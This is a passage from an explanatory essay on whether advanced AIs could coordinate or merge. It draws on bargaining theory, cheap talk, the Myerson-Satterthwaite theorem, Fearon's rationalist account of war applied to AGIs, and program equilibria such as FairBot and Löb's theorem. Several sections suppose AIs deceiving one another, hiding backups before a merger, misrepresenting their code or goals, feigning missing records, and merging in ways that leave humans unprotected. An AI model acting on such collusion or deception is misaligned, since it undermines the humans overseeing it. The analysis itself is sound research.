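Commenters disagreed with Dai about how serious a problem bargaining is. One argued that it is a big obstacle to human cooperation, as when two children fight over a toy or a couple argues about the dishes, and that AIs would face it too. Dai thinks enforcement is usually the bigger problem. Large companies, for example, lose effort to shirking, infighting and empire building because nobody can enforce an agreement to stop. He suggests that AIs able to inspect their own utility functions could more easily apply a formal bargaining rule, although they would still have to choose the rule. Torges is more worried.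 In *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict*, he argues that a catastrophic failure to reach agreement is possible even if each AI is aligned with its developers, and that humans can't safely leave the problem to the AIs. One of his suggestions is that developers build a single joint system from the start, though they would then have to do the bargaining themselves.

Weights that look fair when agents merge may not stay fair. Suppose A and B set A's weight at 1/3 and agree to divide the matter equally if there is a tie. The merged agent soon discovers how to make B's good with 1.9 units of matter instead of 2. This breaks the tie, so it spends all the matter on B's good. Agents that foresaw this might write their shares of matter into the deal instead, but they would give up some of the gains from merging.

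### When the parties expect different things

Harsanyi's theorem requires the agents to agree about probabilities. If they disagree only because they have seen different evidence, they could pool it before merging. But they might also interpret the same evidence differently. Andrew Critch studied this case in *Toward Negotiable Reinforcement Learning* (2017) and proved that unless the merged agent keeps adjusting the weights, some other plan would look better to both parties. The agent has to multiply each party's original weight by the probability that party's beliefs gave to everything the agent has observed since, so influence shifts toward the party whose beliefs better predicted those observations.

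Suppose A starts with a weight of 1/3 and B with 2/3. A gives a certain star a 90% chance of exploding this century, and B gives it a 30% chance. If the star explodes, the new weights are in the ratio 1/3 × 0.9 to 2/3 × 0.3, or 3 to 2, so A's weight rises to 0.6. If it doesn't, the ratio is 1/3 × 0.1 to 2/3 × 0.7, or 1 to 14, so A's weight falls to about 0.07. If the merged agent waits to find out before using the 100 units of matter, A gets all of it if the star explodes, and B gets all of it otherwise.

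Beforehand, both parties prefer this plan to an even split, because A expects 90 of its goods on average instead of 50, and B expects 35 instead of 25. In effect they have made a bet, and at least one of them is overconfident. Small differences in accuracy also compound. If A's beliefs gave a 60% chance to each of 20 things that then happened, and B's gave 50%, A's influence relative to B's would grow 38-fold. A party with a large initial weight could therefore agree to the plan and end up with almost no influence.

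When a commenter raised Critch's result, Dai replied that AIs would choose decision procedures that are "closed under" merging, meaning that merging two such agents produces another agent of the same kind. He suspected that updateless decision theory, which he proposed, already has this property, but he had not worked this out in detail. An agent that follows this theory picks the plan that looked best from its original point of view and doesn't revise its beliefs as it learns more. Dai also mentioned that agents can be uncertain about mathematical facts they haven't had time to compute, a complication that Critch's paper leaves out.

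### Whether communicating AIs are already one agent

A participant in the earlier discussion of merging went further than Dai and claimed that two AIs that can communicate are already indistinguishable from one AI with a different utility function. If the two would together choose some strategy, one can define a single AI that would choose the same strategy. The participant concluded that there is no meaningful way to count AIs.

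In one sense, any two agents act as a single agent maximizing a utility function, because we can always invent a function that gives 1 point to exactly what they do and 0 to everything else. Two armies shelling each other maximize a function that gives 1 point for doing so. But a function invented this way doesn't help predict what they will do next.

The participant also claimed that the pair acts as though its utility function were a combination of the two original ones. The Prisoner's Dilemma is a counterexample. When Tanya and Cinque both confess, each gets 1, so any weighted average of their payoffs is 1. If both stayed silent, it would be 2. A single agent maximizing such an average would never choose for both to confess, but Tanya and Cinque do confess. They would act like that agent only if they could bind themselves to a joint plan, and that ability is most of what separates merging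 from talking.

### Objections to Dai's premises

Hanson found it implausible on its face that AIs would be vastly better at coordinating. Dai replied that AI designers, or evolution among AIs, will be able to explore a much larger range of possible minds than biological evolution did. Dai argued that some of those minds are bound to be much better at coordinating than humans, and that designers or evolution will tend to favor them because coordinating well is a competitive advantage. This argument doesn't depend on AIs merging.

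One commenter doubted that cooperating is always an advantage, since an agent that enjoys the benefits without contributing does even better. Dai replied that he meant only cooperation with some mechanism to make it mutual. This is fair, but the general argument still needs such a mechanism, for example the verified merger in his second premise.

The premise about representing goals may be the most doubtful. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios* explains that early writers on AI safety often expected advanced AI to have an elegant design that similarly intelligent agents could inspect. Highly transparent agents whose goals are stored in a compact formal form could merge their utility functions. But modern AI systems consist largely of neural networks, which contain billions of numbers and no line of code that specifies the goal. One of Dai's commenters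 objected that even an AI that behaves as if it maximizes a utility function might encode that function in a way that is hard to extract.

Dai replied that AIs could merge without writing their goals down as formulas. They could isolate the parts of their networks that encode the goals and build an agent that maximizes a weighted average of those parts' outputs. If some AIs couldn't separate their goals from the rest of their networks, AIs that could would merge and outcompete them. This would require the AIs with separable goals to be almost as capable as the others and to arrive before the others had taken control of everything important.

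In *Why should we expect AIs to coordinate well*, a 2023 discussion, someone made the same objection more bluntly. If AIs have no explicit utility functions, saying that they could merge them is not much better than saying that humans could. Dai replied that he thinks an AI that keeps improving itself will probably end up with a stable, explicit representation of its values, because this protects it from manipulation and gradual changes in its goals, and makes coordination easier. Even without one, he said, AIs could negotiate and build a successor whose values are a compromise. He added that AIs with simple values, such as maximizing paperclips, would have an advantage at both, which seems like bad news for humans, whose values are complicated.

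The second answer assumes less than the 2019 argument, because agents can build a successor without perfectly understanding their own goals. They do need to check that the successor has the right goals, though. AI companies already find this hard when they build successors to their models, even with only one company's wishes involved. Superintelligent agents would presumably be better at checking, but the successors they had to check would also be more complicated.

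Engineers already merge AI models in one sense, by averaging the numbers inside two networks that usually began as copies of the same model. The result can combine the skills of both. But this doesn't involve two agents with conflicting goals agreeing on a compromise, so it is weak evidence for the kind of merging Dai has in mind.

The commenter who doubted explicit utility functions also thought that coordination might be harder for AIs than for humans. Humans have bodies, so they find it hard to hide from the government after breaking an agreement, whereas code can copy itself anywhere in the world. AIs might also be less predictable to each other, because their goals and ways of thinking could vary much more than those of humans. Dai referred this commenter to his argument about the range of possible minds. That argument partly answers the worry about unfamiliar minds, because AIs that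 wanted partners could choose designs that other AIs find easy to understand. It is less helpful against the worry about copying. Before a merger, A could hide a backup of itself that still had A's old goals. The backup wouldn't be much of a threat without computers and energy, so B would mainly need to be sure that A had handed over everything that a backup could use. That may be hard to verify if the parties are in different galaxies.

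Other commenters argued about whether AIs could prove what they are. One thought they could show each other their source code and exact memories, which humans can't do. Another replied that an AI might choose what code to show to get the other to do what it wants. Whether software can prove that it is running the code it displays matters for binding promises in general. Building a successor together avoids part of the problem, since both parties can watch it being built, but either party could still misrepresent what it wants while they are deciding what the successor should value.

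It is also unclear how soon agents could merge. A reviewer of Dai's post, who expects cooperation to keep getting easier, pointed out that most technologies have not disrupted centuries-long trends in how people resolve conflicts. In a separate discussion, another skeptic argued that the ability to coordinate will grow gradually and that current AIs can't merge at all. Someone replied that gradual growth doesn't prevent sufficiently advanced AIs from eventually acting as a single agent. Both could be right. If merging is centuries away, Hanson's laws might be useful until then.

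### Copies and connected brains

AIs might not need to negotiate a merger if they started out identical. A company can copy an AI model millions of times and give every copy the same additional training. Some writers think it makes more sense to treat the copies as one agent than as millions.

Whether this is right depends on what the copies want. If an AI wants there to be as many paperclips as possible, so does its copy, and neither cares which of them makes the paperclips. But if an AI wants to keep itself running, its copy wants to keep *itself* running, and their goals conflict if there is only enough electricity for one. Their goals have the same description, but "itself" refers to a different agent in each case. Human goals often refer to oneself in this way. People want to enjoy their own lives, see their own children and be admired. In the 2023 discussion, a participant asked what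 would happen if many uploaded copies of a man named John decided that the Johns should be in charge. The reply was that cooperating even with a near-copy of yourself isn't trivial, and that the Johns would mostly end up working for different groups of humans.

Copies also have different experiences after the copying. Two Johns who work for rival employers for ten years may no longer agree about much.

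Carl Shulman considers how such groups might nevertheless become unified in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010). An emulation is a program that imitates a particular human brain closely enough to do that person's work. Emulations would be cheap to copy, and Shulman argues that competition would favor "superorganisms", groups of related copies whose members are willing to sacrifice themselves for the group. A copy that doesn't mind being deleted at the end of the day can do a task and then make room for another copy. A superorganism could test a candidate's loyalty by putting copies of it in many situations, and could regularly replace its members with a trusted saved version before they diverge. Shulman thinks superorganisms might make global coordination problems easier to solve, but also make human values more likely to lose out.

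Kaj Sotala and Harri Valpola describe a different kind of unity in *Coalescing Minds* (2012). They imagine artificial connections between brains, perhaps through an exocortex, an artificial extension that works with a brain as seamlessly as its own parts do. A weak connection would just improve communication, but a strong enough one might turn two minds into one. This would be like reversing a split-brain operation, in which surgeons cut the main connection between the two halves of a patient's brain, and the halves sometimes seem to act on different information afterward.

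Dai's AIs would combine their goals but would not need to share memories. The members of Shulman's superorganisms would remain separate minds that work for the same goal, because the group selects members that do. Sotala and Valpola's minds would share memories and thoughts, and any agreement about goals would have to come from that sharing. The agreement might be incomplete, since even an ordinary person, with only one brain, can want both to lose weight and to eat cake. An advantage of connecting minds gradually, compared with Dai's merger, is that the parties could stop if they didn't like the results. But they could also threaten to stop, so the bargaining would continue.

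### How bodies and colonies stay united

Biology has already produced agents made of other agents. The ancestors of animals were single cells that competed with each other, and a human body now contains tens of trillions of cells that mostly work together.

An animal's body grows from one cell by repeated division, so its cells have nearly identical genes. A skin cell whose death benefits the body therefore helps to pass on copies of its own genes through the sperm or eggs. Each generation starts again from a single cell, which removes most of the differences that built up between the parent's cells. Shulman's superorganisms would similarly remove differences between their members by replacing them with a saved version.

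In aggregative organisms, separate cells come together instead. The social amoeba *Dictyostelium discoideum* lives as single cells in the soil. When food runs out, thousands of cells gather into a slug that crawls to a better place and turns into a stalk with spores on top. About a fifth of the cells die to form the stalk, and the rest can reproduce. When the cells come from different strains, each strain would do best if the others supplied the stalk, and biologists have found strains that contribute less than their share. Complex bodies with many kinds of cells have evolved mostly in clonal organisms. A merger between unrelated AIs would resemble the amoebas' slug more than an animal's body, at least until the AIs had replaced their separate goals with a common one.

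Honeybee colonies are often called superorganisms too, but their workers have partly conflicting interests. A worker can't mate, but she can lay unfertilized eggs, which develop into males. She shares half her genes with her own son and a quarter with a son of the queen. The queen mates with many males, so most workers are half-sisters. If the queen has had ten mates, a worker shares only about 15% of her genes with another worker's son. A worker would therefore pass on the most genes if she raised her own sons but stopped other workers from raising theirs. In 1989 Francis Ratnieks and Kirk Visscher reported that workers eat eggs that other workers lay, a practice known as worker policing. Only about one adult male in a thousand is a worker's son. The colony looks as if it has one goal partly because the workers constantly destroy each other's eggs.

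Even a body made of genetically identical cells needs defenses against its own cells. Cells sometimes mutate as they divide, and a mutant that divides faster than its neighbors can spread and harm the body, as happens in cancer. Damaged cells often stop dividing or kill themselves, and the immune system destroys some of those that don't. Larger animals have more cells that could become cancerous, and some seem to have evolved stronger defenses. Elephants have about twenty copies of TP53, a gene that helps stop damaged cells from dividing, while humans have one. This may partly explain why elephants get less cancer than their size would suggest.

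A merged superintelligence would have some advantages over a body. Software can be copied exactly, and a copy can be checked against the original, so random mutations should be much rarer. But an AI that learns has to change, and if it ran on computers light-years apart, its parts would change in different ways for years before they could compare those changes. It would probably need some way to detect and correct parts that had begun to pursue goals of their own. This would do some of what law does in a society, but it would not give humans the protection that Hanson hoped for, because humans would not be among the parts.

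## Private information and the incentive to mislead

Before two agents merge or make any other deal, each usually has to find out what the other wants and how well the other would do without the deal. The simplest way is to ask, but an agent may gain by lying because its answer affects the terms. A fast, clear channel can transmit false answers just as easily as true ones.

### What cheap talk can change

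Cheap talk doesn't change the outcome of a Prisoner's Dilemma played only once, because each player does better by confessing whatever the other does. Cinque also couldn't learn anything about Tanya's plans from her promise to stay silent, since she wants him to stay silent whether or not she plans to confess.

It looks more useful in the stag hunt, although in Skyrms's version a hare hunter has a reason to say "Stag" falsely. The economist Robert Aumann made a similar objection in 1990, with an example in which each player gets the following, written here as a stag hunt:

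| | Partner hunts stag | Partner hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| Hunt stag | 9 | 0 |
| Hunt hare | 8 | 7 |

A hunter who goes for a hare gets 8 if his partner goes for the stag and 7 if his partner also goes for a hare, so he will say "Stag" whatever he intends to do. The partner should be more than 87.5% sure that the hunter will go for the stag before doing so himself, and the announcement gives him little reason to be that sure because every hunter would make it.

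Aumann's objection is most convincing if the speaker has already decided what to hunt. A speaker who is still undecided, and who expects his partner to believe him, does best to say "Stag" and then hunt it, since a payoff of 9 beats 8. So whether the announcement works depends on whether both hunters expect it to. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4*, notes that every cheap-talk game has a "babbling" equilibrium, in which the listener ignores all messages and the speaker has no reason to make them informative. Greater intelligence wouldn't necessarily get two agents out of this equilibrium, because each is responding sensibly to the other.

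### How much a biased adviser can say

Most agents have interests that partly overlap. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) studies an adviser who knows something that a listener needs to know. The adviser might be an engineer who knows how high a flood wall a town needs and would like it to be slightly higher. In the standard numerical version, the adviser sees a number between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely, and sends a message to the listener, who then chooses a number as the action. The listener wants the action to equal the true number, while the adviser wants it to be higher by a fixed amount, called the bias. Each loses the square of the distance between the action and their own ideal.

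Suppose the bias is 0.1 and the listener believes whatever number the adviser gives. If the truth is 0.5, the adviser says 0.6. The listener can foresee this and subtract 0.1, but then the adviser will say 0.7, so exact reports are never believable.

Vague reports can be credible. Suppose the adviser says "low" for numbers below 0.3 and "high" for the rest. The listener then chooses the middle of the reported range, which is 0.15 for "low" and 0.65 for "high". An adviser who sees exactly 0.3 would like the action to be 0.4, which is equally far from 0.15 and 0.65. The adviser prefers to say "low" for any number below 0.3 and "high" for any number above it, and so has no reason to lie.

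No third message can fit. For the adviser to be indifferent at each boundary, each range has to be longer than the one below it by four times the bias, as Wolitzky derives. With a bias of 0.1, three ranges would have a total length of more than 0 + 0.4 + 0.8 = 1.2, and there is only 1 to divide. From a bias of 0.25 upward, even two ranges don't fit, and the adviser can say nothing useful. The same arithmetic gives the limit for smaller biases:

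| Bias | Most messages with different meanings |
|---|---|
| 0.25 or more | 1, which tells the listener nothing |
| 0.1 | 2 |
| 0.05 | 3 |
| 0.01 | 7 |
| 0.001 | 22 |

Reducing the bias a hundredfold, from 0.1 to 0.001, allows only eleven times as many messages. An adviser who disagrees even very slightly with the listener still has to be vague, even over a perfect channel.

The adviser suffers from this too. With a bias of 0.1 and two messages, the listener loses about 0.031 on average and the adviser about 0.041. If the adviser could bind itself to always report the exact number, the listener would lose nothing and the adviser would lose only 0.01. The adviser would therefore promise to be honest before seeing the number, but would rather exaggerate once it has seen it. A superintelligent adviser would have the same problem, since the model assumes that both parties reason perfectly.

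Random errors in the channel can improve communication. *Noisy talk* (Blume, Board and Kawamura, 2007) analyses a channel that occasionally replaces the adviser's message with a random one. With a bias of 0.1 and one random message in 126, the adviser can use three messages instead of two, and the listener's average loss falls from 37/1200 to 36/1200. On hearing the lowest message, the listener allows for the chance that it is an error and chooses 0.1 instead of 0.02. Because the adviser wants higher actions, this makes an adviser with a very low number willing to admit it. The gain is small here, but for biases between 0.25 and 0.5, a noisy channel can carry some information when a perfect one carries none.

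Advisers can be more honest in other settings. If the true number can only be 0, 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75, an adviser with a bias of 0.1 tells the truth, because even the smallest lie would push the action too high even for the adviser. Wolitzky also describes a seller with two goods who wants the buyer to take either one. The buyer won't believe that both are excellent, but will believe the seller about which is better, because the seller doesn't care which one the buyer takes. In the example, this advice raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3.

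A listener with two advisers can do better still by comparing their reports. If the reports differ, the listener can choose something that both advisers would hate, so neither gains by being the only one to lie. This works only if such an option exists. It also fails if the advisers agree on a lie beforehand, which good communication between them would make easier.

### Bargains that fail although both sides would gain

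In bargaining, each side has private information and a reason to distort it. Suppose a seller owns an object that a buyer wants. Each knows what the object is worth to itself and thinks the other's value is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. Both could gain from a trade whenever the buyer's value is higher than the seller's. *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (Myerson and Satterthwaite, 1983) proves that no bargaining rules can make trade happen in exactly those cases. This holds even if the rules allow any number of offers and messages or use a mediator.

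The theorem applies to one buyer and one seller who care only about the object and their average monetary gain. Their values for the object must be independent, and each can fall anywhere in its own range, with the two ranges overlapping. Either party can refuse to take part if it expects to lose, and no outsider adds money to the deal.

One simple procedure is for both to name a price at the same time. If the buyer's price is higher, they trade at the midpoint, and otherwise they don't trade. Naming one's true value would be a mistake, because each side can improve the price by shading its bid. In an equilibrium that Chatterjee and Samuelson found, the two bids are:

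seller's price = ⅔ × (seller's value) + ¼

buyer's price = ⅔ × (buyer's value) + 1/12

If the object is worth 0.4 to the seller and 0.6 to the buyer, the seller asks for about 0.52 and the buyer offers about 0.48. They don't trade, although any price between 0.4 and 0.6 would have made both better off. When they bid this way, they trade only if the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least 1/4.

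Myerson and Satterthwaite show that no other rules achieve a higher average gain in this case. If every worthwhile trade took place, the parties would together gain 1/6 on average. To find what they actually gain, we can add up the gaps d of at least 1/4, weighting each by how common it is:

∫ d(1 − d) dd, from ¼ to 1, = 9/64

This is about 84% of 1/6. The trades that fail are the ones with the least to gain, but they make up 7/16, or about 44%, of all worthwhile trades.

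The textbook chapter *18.2 Myerson-Satterthwaite Theorem* explains why some loss is unavoidable. Rules that always produce the right trades can make honesty the best choice for both buyer and seller only if they give each of them the entire gain from trade. That adds up to twice what the trade produces, so an outsider would have to contribute 1/6 on average.

The loss comes from incentives, and more intelligence would not remove it. Both parties in the model already calculate perfectly how far to shade their bids. The model would no longer apply if a superintelligent buyer could observe the seller's value, but a superintelligent seller would have a strong incentive to hide it.

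The theorem's result depends on its conditions. Myerson and Satterthwaite give an example in which the seller's value is either 1 or 4 and the buyer's is either 0 or 3. The only worthwhile trade is between a seller with a value of 1 and a buyer with a value of 3, and both would accept a fixed price of 2. *Efficient Bilateral Trade* also cites a series of results showing that trade approaches full efficiency as the numbers of buyers and sellers grow. Millions of AIs trading computing time could therefore come close to full efficiency, but two superintelligences bargaining over a galaxy would be in what the textbook chapter calls the worst case.

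### Why rational agents fight

Armed rivals may fight if their negotiations fail, whereas a seller whose sale falls through at least keeps the object. Fighting is puzzling if both rivals are rational because, as with the paperclip and thumbtack AIs, the costs of war leave room for a settlement that both sides prefer. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asks why rational states might fail to reach such a settlement.

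Suppose A and B dispute territory worth 1. A has a 0.6 chance of winning a war, the winner would take everything, and each side would lose 0.1 from the fighting itself. A then expects 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 from war, and B expects 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3. Both do better under any peaceful split that gives A between 0.5 and 0.7. More generally, the range runs from A's chance of winning minus A's losses from fighting to A's chance of winning plus B's losses from fighting. This assumes that neither side likes gambling for its own sake, and that they can divide the territory or compensate each other with something else.

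Now suppose A doesn't know B's cost. A thinks there is a 60% chance that it is 0.3 and a 40% chance that it is 0.1, and A can make one demand, which B must accept or fight. If B's cost is 0.1, it will give up at most 0.7 of the territory, but if its cost is 0.3, it will give up as much as 0.9. By demanding 0.7, A gets 0.7 for certain. By demanding 0.9, A gets 0.9 if B's cost is high and a war worth 0.5 if it is low, for an average of 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.74. So A demands 0.9, and war breaks out 40% of the time. War happens because A doesn't know the most B will give up, even though at either cost there are peaceful divisions that both sides prefer to war.

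If B tells A that its cost of war is low, A ignores the claim, because B would say this whatever its cost was to get A to demand less. Fearon proves that if announcements have no direct effect on either side's payoff and A doesn't choose its demand at random, the risk of war is the same as if B had said nothing.

An announcement can be informative if making it requires a sacrifice or a risk. Mobilizing an army, for example, shows resolve because a state unwilling to fight would be afraid to do it. But mobilizing is believable partly because it creates a danger of war, so it can make war more likely overall.

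In July 1914, the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. The Germans understood the warning but gave it little weight. A few days earlier, their foreign secretary had predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg". Russia would have had a reason to give the same warning if it had been bluffing.

States can also disagree about who would win a war. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. In a dispute over territory worth 1, where fighting would bring each side losses worth 0.1, a state that is 90% sure of winning will hold out for at least 0.8, and one that gives itself a 50% chance will hold out for at least 0.4. Those demands add up to more than 1, so no division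 of the territory can satisfy both. Japan knew more than Russia did about the quality of its own army, and it had better intelligence about Russian forces. But the Russians would not have believed Japanese boasts, and showing them proof might have helped them prepare.

Intelligence would remove some of these disagreements. Fearon argues that fully rational agents with the same information should agree about the odds. So superintelligences could still go to war because each had facts that the other lacked, but not because they interpreted the same facts differently.

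*War Is in the Error Term*, a reply to Fearon, argues that his conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient. In the worked example, for instance, if A thought there was only a 40% chance that B's cost was high, demanding 0.9 would give A 0.66 on average, so A would demand 0.7 and there would be no war. Private information makes war between rational agents possible, but how often they fight depends on details such as what they believe about each other's costs.

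### Advanced AIs with secrets

In *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, Clifton applies Fearon's account to AGIs, AI systems with abilities as general as those of humans. Clifton argues that, apart from a few implausible cases, rational agents fight wars that all sides would rather have avoided for three reasons: they have private information that they can't or won't disclose, they can't commit to peace, or they fail to settle on the same peaceful agreement. The essay is part of a series by Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni (2022), *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?*

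AGIs might be much better than states at sharing private information. An AGI could copy itself and let a rival inspect the copy. If a full inspection would expose a dangerous weakness, each side could let copies of both AGIs inspect each other and report only what the bargain requires. States cannot do this. Japan, for example, could not have given Russia a copy of its general staff that would disclose one fact and keep the rest secret.

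Clifton gives several reasons why AGIs might still fight. Designing a more transparent successor takes time, and a rival might use that time to gain a decisive advantage. AIs might also be able to start a destructive war before they can redesign themselves or understand each other's inner workings. Both problems are temporary, so they matter less for mature superintelligences, provided more than one survives the early period.

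Limits on computation could be permanent. A vast AI civilization's willingness to fight might depend on so many things that a rival could discover it only by running simulations that require a lot of computation. The rival would also have to check that it was simulating the real civilization and not a more fearsome version. As computing power grew, the rival could run these simulations more easily, but the civilization it was simulating would also become more complicated.

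Clifton warns that small improvements in disclosure could increase conflict even if perfect disclosure would end it, and the example of A and B shows how. Suppose A initially thinks there is a 40% chance that B's cost is high, so it demands 0.7 and there is peace. A then gets a spy, whose report is equally likely to raise this estimate to 60% or lower it to 20%. If the estimate rises, A demands 0.9, and B fights 40% of the time. Because this happens after half of the possible reports, the spy increases the risk of war from zero to 20%, even though the reports are accurate on average.

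Some goals would also make peace harder to reach. An AI that valued its rival's losses would have less to lose from war, because the damage to the rival would partly make up for its own. If this reduced each side's net loss from war from 0.1 to 0.02, the peaceful range in the original example would shrink from 0.5–0.7 to 0.58–0.62, leaving much less room for error. Clifton notes that training could produce such goals by accident, for instance if developers select the agents that do best relative to their opponents.

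### When agents can prove what they say

A and B would be much better off if B could prove its cost. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom began a line of research on situations where such proof is possible. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes these as situations in which agents can withhold information but cannot lie.

Suppose sellers have goods whose quality is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. They can prove the quality for free, and buyers pay a price equal to the quality they expect. If every seller stayed silent, buyers would pay 50, so sellers with a quality above 50 would prove it. The silent sellers would then have an average quality of 25, so those above 25 would prove theirs. This process, which economists call unraveling, continues until only the worst seller has no reason to prove quality, and buyers can infer that a seller who stays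 silent has the worst goods.

The same thing happens to A and B. If B's cost is 0.1, B proves it and A demands 0.7. If B says nothing, A concludes that B's cost is 0.3 and demands 0.9, which B accepts. They avoid war even though B never admits to a high cost. The biased adviser would also reveal everything, because a listener who got no proof would assume the lowest number consistent with the adviser's silence. Verification can therefore solve problems that talk alone cannot.

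Unraveling is less complete when proof is expensive. If proving quality costs a seller 10, sellers whose goods have a quality below 20 stay silent. A seller at exactly 20 would keep 10 after paying for the proof, the same amount buyers pay silent sellers, whose goods have an average quality of 10.

It also stops early if the listener isn't sure that the speaker has any proof. Suppose half the sellers, chosen at random, can't prove their quality. Sellers who have proof, but whose quality is below about 41, can then hide among them by staying silent. Buyers pay a silent seller about 41, since many silent sellers have good products but no proof. An AI could exploit this by claiming, perhaps truthfully, that it kept no records or doesn't fully understand its own goals.

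Sometimes an agent can't prove a claim without revealing information that the other side could exploit. Clifton imagines an agent that can prove its military strength only by revealing a secret technology. If it could prove its strength separately, unraveling would work as usual. Otherwise, it might prefer to be underestimated. It could share the secret safely if the other side first made a binding promise not to exploit it, and Clifton reports that an efficient equilibrium always exists when agents can disclose information on such conditions. The agents would still need a way to make the promise binding.

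Finally, some facts can't be proven. B can show how many weapons it owns, but not how much it minds losing them, which also affects how bad a war would be for B.

### Whether lie detection would outpace lying

If there were a perfect lie detector, agents could withhold information but not lie, so every statement would count as proof. It is unclear whether greater intelligence would bring us closer to such a detector, because liars would also become more intelligent.

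The listener has some advantages in detecting lies. A liar has to keep its story consistent with everything the listener might already know, and a more capable listener knows more and notices more. If the listener can inspect a copy of the liar, it can ask the same question in thousands of situations and look for inconsistent answers. But the liar chooses what to lie about, and it can study the listener and practice against it. It can also avoid learning facts it would otherwise have to hide. If both sides improve equally, the chance of catching a lie might stay about the same.

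Even an imperfect detector could prevent some wars. In the earlier case where A thinks there is a 60% chance that B's cost is high, suppose B always claims that it is low, and A has a detector that never flags a true claim and catches half of all lies. A claim that passes is then true with probability 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.3), or about 57%. That is high enough that A demands only 0.7, so there is no war. If the detector catches B lying, A demands 0.9 and B accepts. B keeps lying because it loses nothing if caught and gets 0.3 instead of 0.1 if it succeeds.

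This works only if the detector catches more than a third of lies. If it catches fewer, a claim that passes is more likely to be false than true, so A goes back to demanding 0.9. B would accept if it stood to lose a lot by fighting, but an honest B that would lose little would have to fight, because other agents had become too good at imitating it.

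## Binding promises and readable source code

Even agents that could prove everything they said might still break their promises. In the discussion of *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost*, a commenter suggested that war happens only when two sides disagree about who would win, so AIs that were better at settling this would fight less. Dai replied with his example of two countries that could roll a die instead of fighting. War would cost each side $1 trillion, and the stronger country, A, would have a 90% chance of conquering B. A could still invade if it lost the roll.

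Suppose control of B is worth $20 trillion to each side. After losing the roll, A can expect to gain 0.9 × 20 − 1 = $17 trillion by invading, so it will. B can foresee this when it compares its options:

| What B faces | B's chance of staying independent | B's average result |
|---|---|---|
| War at once | 10% | 0.1 × 20 − 1 = $1 trillion |
| A die roll that A honors | 10% | 0.1 × 20 = $2 trillion |
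| A die roll, then an invasion if A loses it | 1% | 0.01 × 20 − 0.1 × 1 = $0.1 trillion |

B therefore fights, and each side loses $1 trillion. Neither has hidden anything from the other, but they have no way to enforce a deal. People usually rely on courts and police for that, and two superintelligences might have no such authority above them. But if they are software, they might be able to show each other the code that determines what they will do.

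### Submitting a program instead of a move

The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz worked out a version of this idea in 2004. In his Prisoner's Dilemma, Tanya and Cinque each write a program instead of choosing a move directly. A computer runs both programs, giving each one the text of the other as input, and each program outputs "silent" or "confess". The payoffs are the same as before.

Suppose Cinque submits CliqueBot, a program that stays silent if the other program's text is identical to its own and confesses otherwise. If Tanya submits an exact copy, both stay silent and she gets 2. If she submits anything else, Cinque's program confesses, and the most she can get is 1. So if either of them submits CliqueBot, the other does best to submit it too.

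This is a program equilibrium, meaning neither player can gain by submitting a different program. In the original game, Tanya gained by confessing because her choice had no effect on Cinque's. Here, submitting a program that would betray him changes what his program does.

CliqueBot is fragile, though, because it does not cooperate with a program that behaves identically but is formatted differently or written in another programming language (Levine, 2026, *Math for AI Safety*). Tanya and Cinque would have to agree on the exact text beforehand. The paperclip AI and the thumbtack AI, from different galaxies, would not arrive with identical code.

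### Cooperation by proof

A more flexible program would look at what the other program does, regardless of how it is written. FairBot, which Mihály Bárász and colleagues analyzed in 2014, stays silent if it can prove that the other program will stay silent against it. It looks for this proof in a formal system such as Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms about whole numbers. The system can also describe programs and proofs, because they can be encoded as numbers.

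FairBot stays silent against a program that always stays silent, and confesses against one that always confesses. Two FairBots also cooperate with each other, even though the reasoning seems circular, since each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will. Their cooperation follows from a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. By this theorem, if a system can prove "if S has a proof, then S is true" for some statement S, then it can prove S.

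The argument uses a sentence that refers to itself. Let L be the sentence "if L has a proof, then S is true."

1. Suppose L has a proof. The system can check that proof, so it can also prove that L has one.
2. Combining this with what L states, the system can prove S.
3. So if L has a proof, S has a proof too. By the theorem's assumption, S is then true.
4. The system can follow this reasoning itself, so it has proved "if L has a proof, then S is true." But that is L, so L has a proof.
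5. Since L has a proof, step 2 now supplies a proof of S.

Let S be "both FairBots stay silent." If S had a proof, both FairBots would eventually find it and stay silent, so S would be true. The system can prove this from the code of the two programs. By Löb's theorem, S then has a proof, and the FairBots stay silent when they find it.

No opponent can exploit FairBot, as long as the system proves only true statements, because FairBot never stays silent without proof that the other program will too. The payoffs for these programs are as follows, with Tanya's first in each pair:

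| Tanya's program | Cinque: always silent | Cinque: always confess | Cinque: CliqueBot | Cinque: FairBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always silent | 2, 2 | 0, 3 | 0, 3 | 2, 2 |
| Always confess | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| CliqueBot | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | 2, 2 | 1, 1 |
| FairBot | 2, 2 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 2, 2 |

This table has three equilibria: both players submit CliqueBot, both submit FairBot, or both submit the program that always confesses.

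The original FairBot has no time limit, so it would search forever against a program that always confesses. Critch's version stops searching and confesses if there is no proof below a certain length. Critch proved a bounded form of Löb's theorem, which implies that two copies of this program cooperate if the length limit is high enough. According to Levine, how high it must be is still an open problem.

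*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) checks the cooperation result with Lean, software that verifies mathematical proofs. AI agents wrote most of the roughly 159,000 lines of code, but nobody has to trust the agents, because Lean checks every step.

Small changes to these programs can have surprising effects. CupodBot stays silent unless it can prove that the other program will confess. Two CupodBots confess against each other, even though this rule sounds more generous than FairBot's. If there were a proof that both confess, both would find it and confess. By Löb's theorem, this implies that such a proof exists, so both confess.

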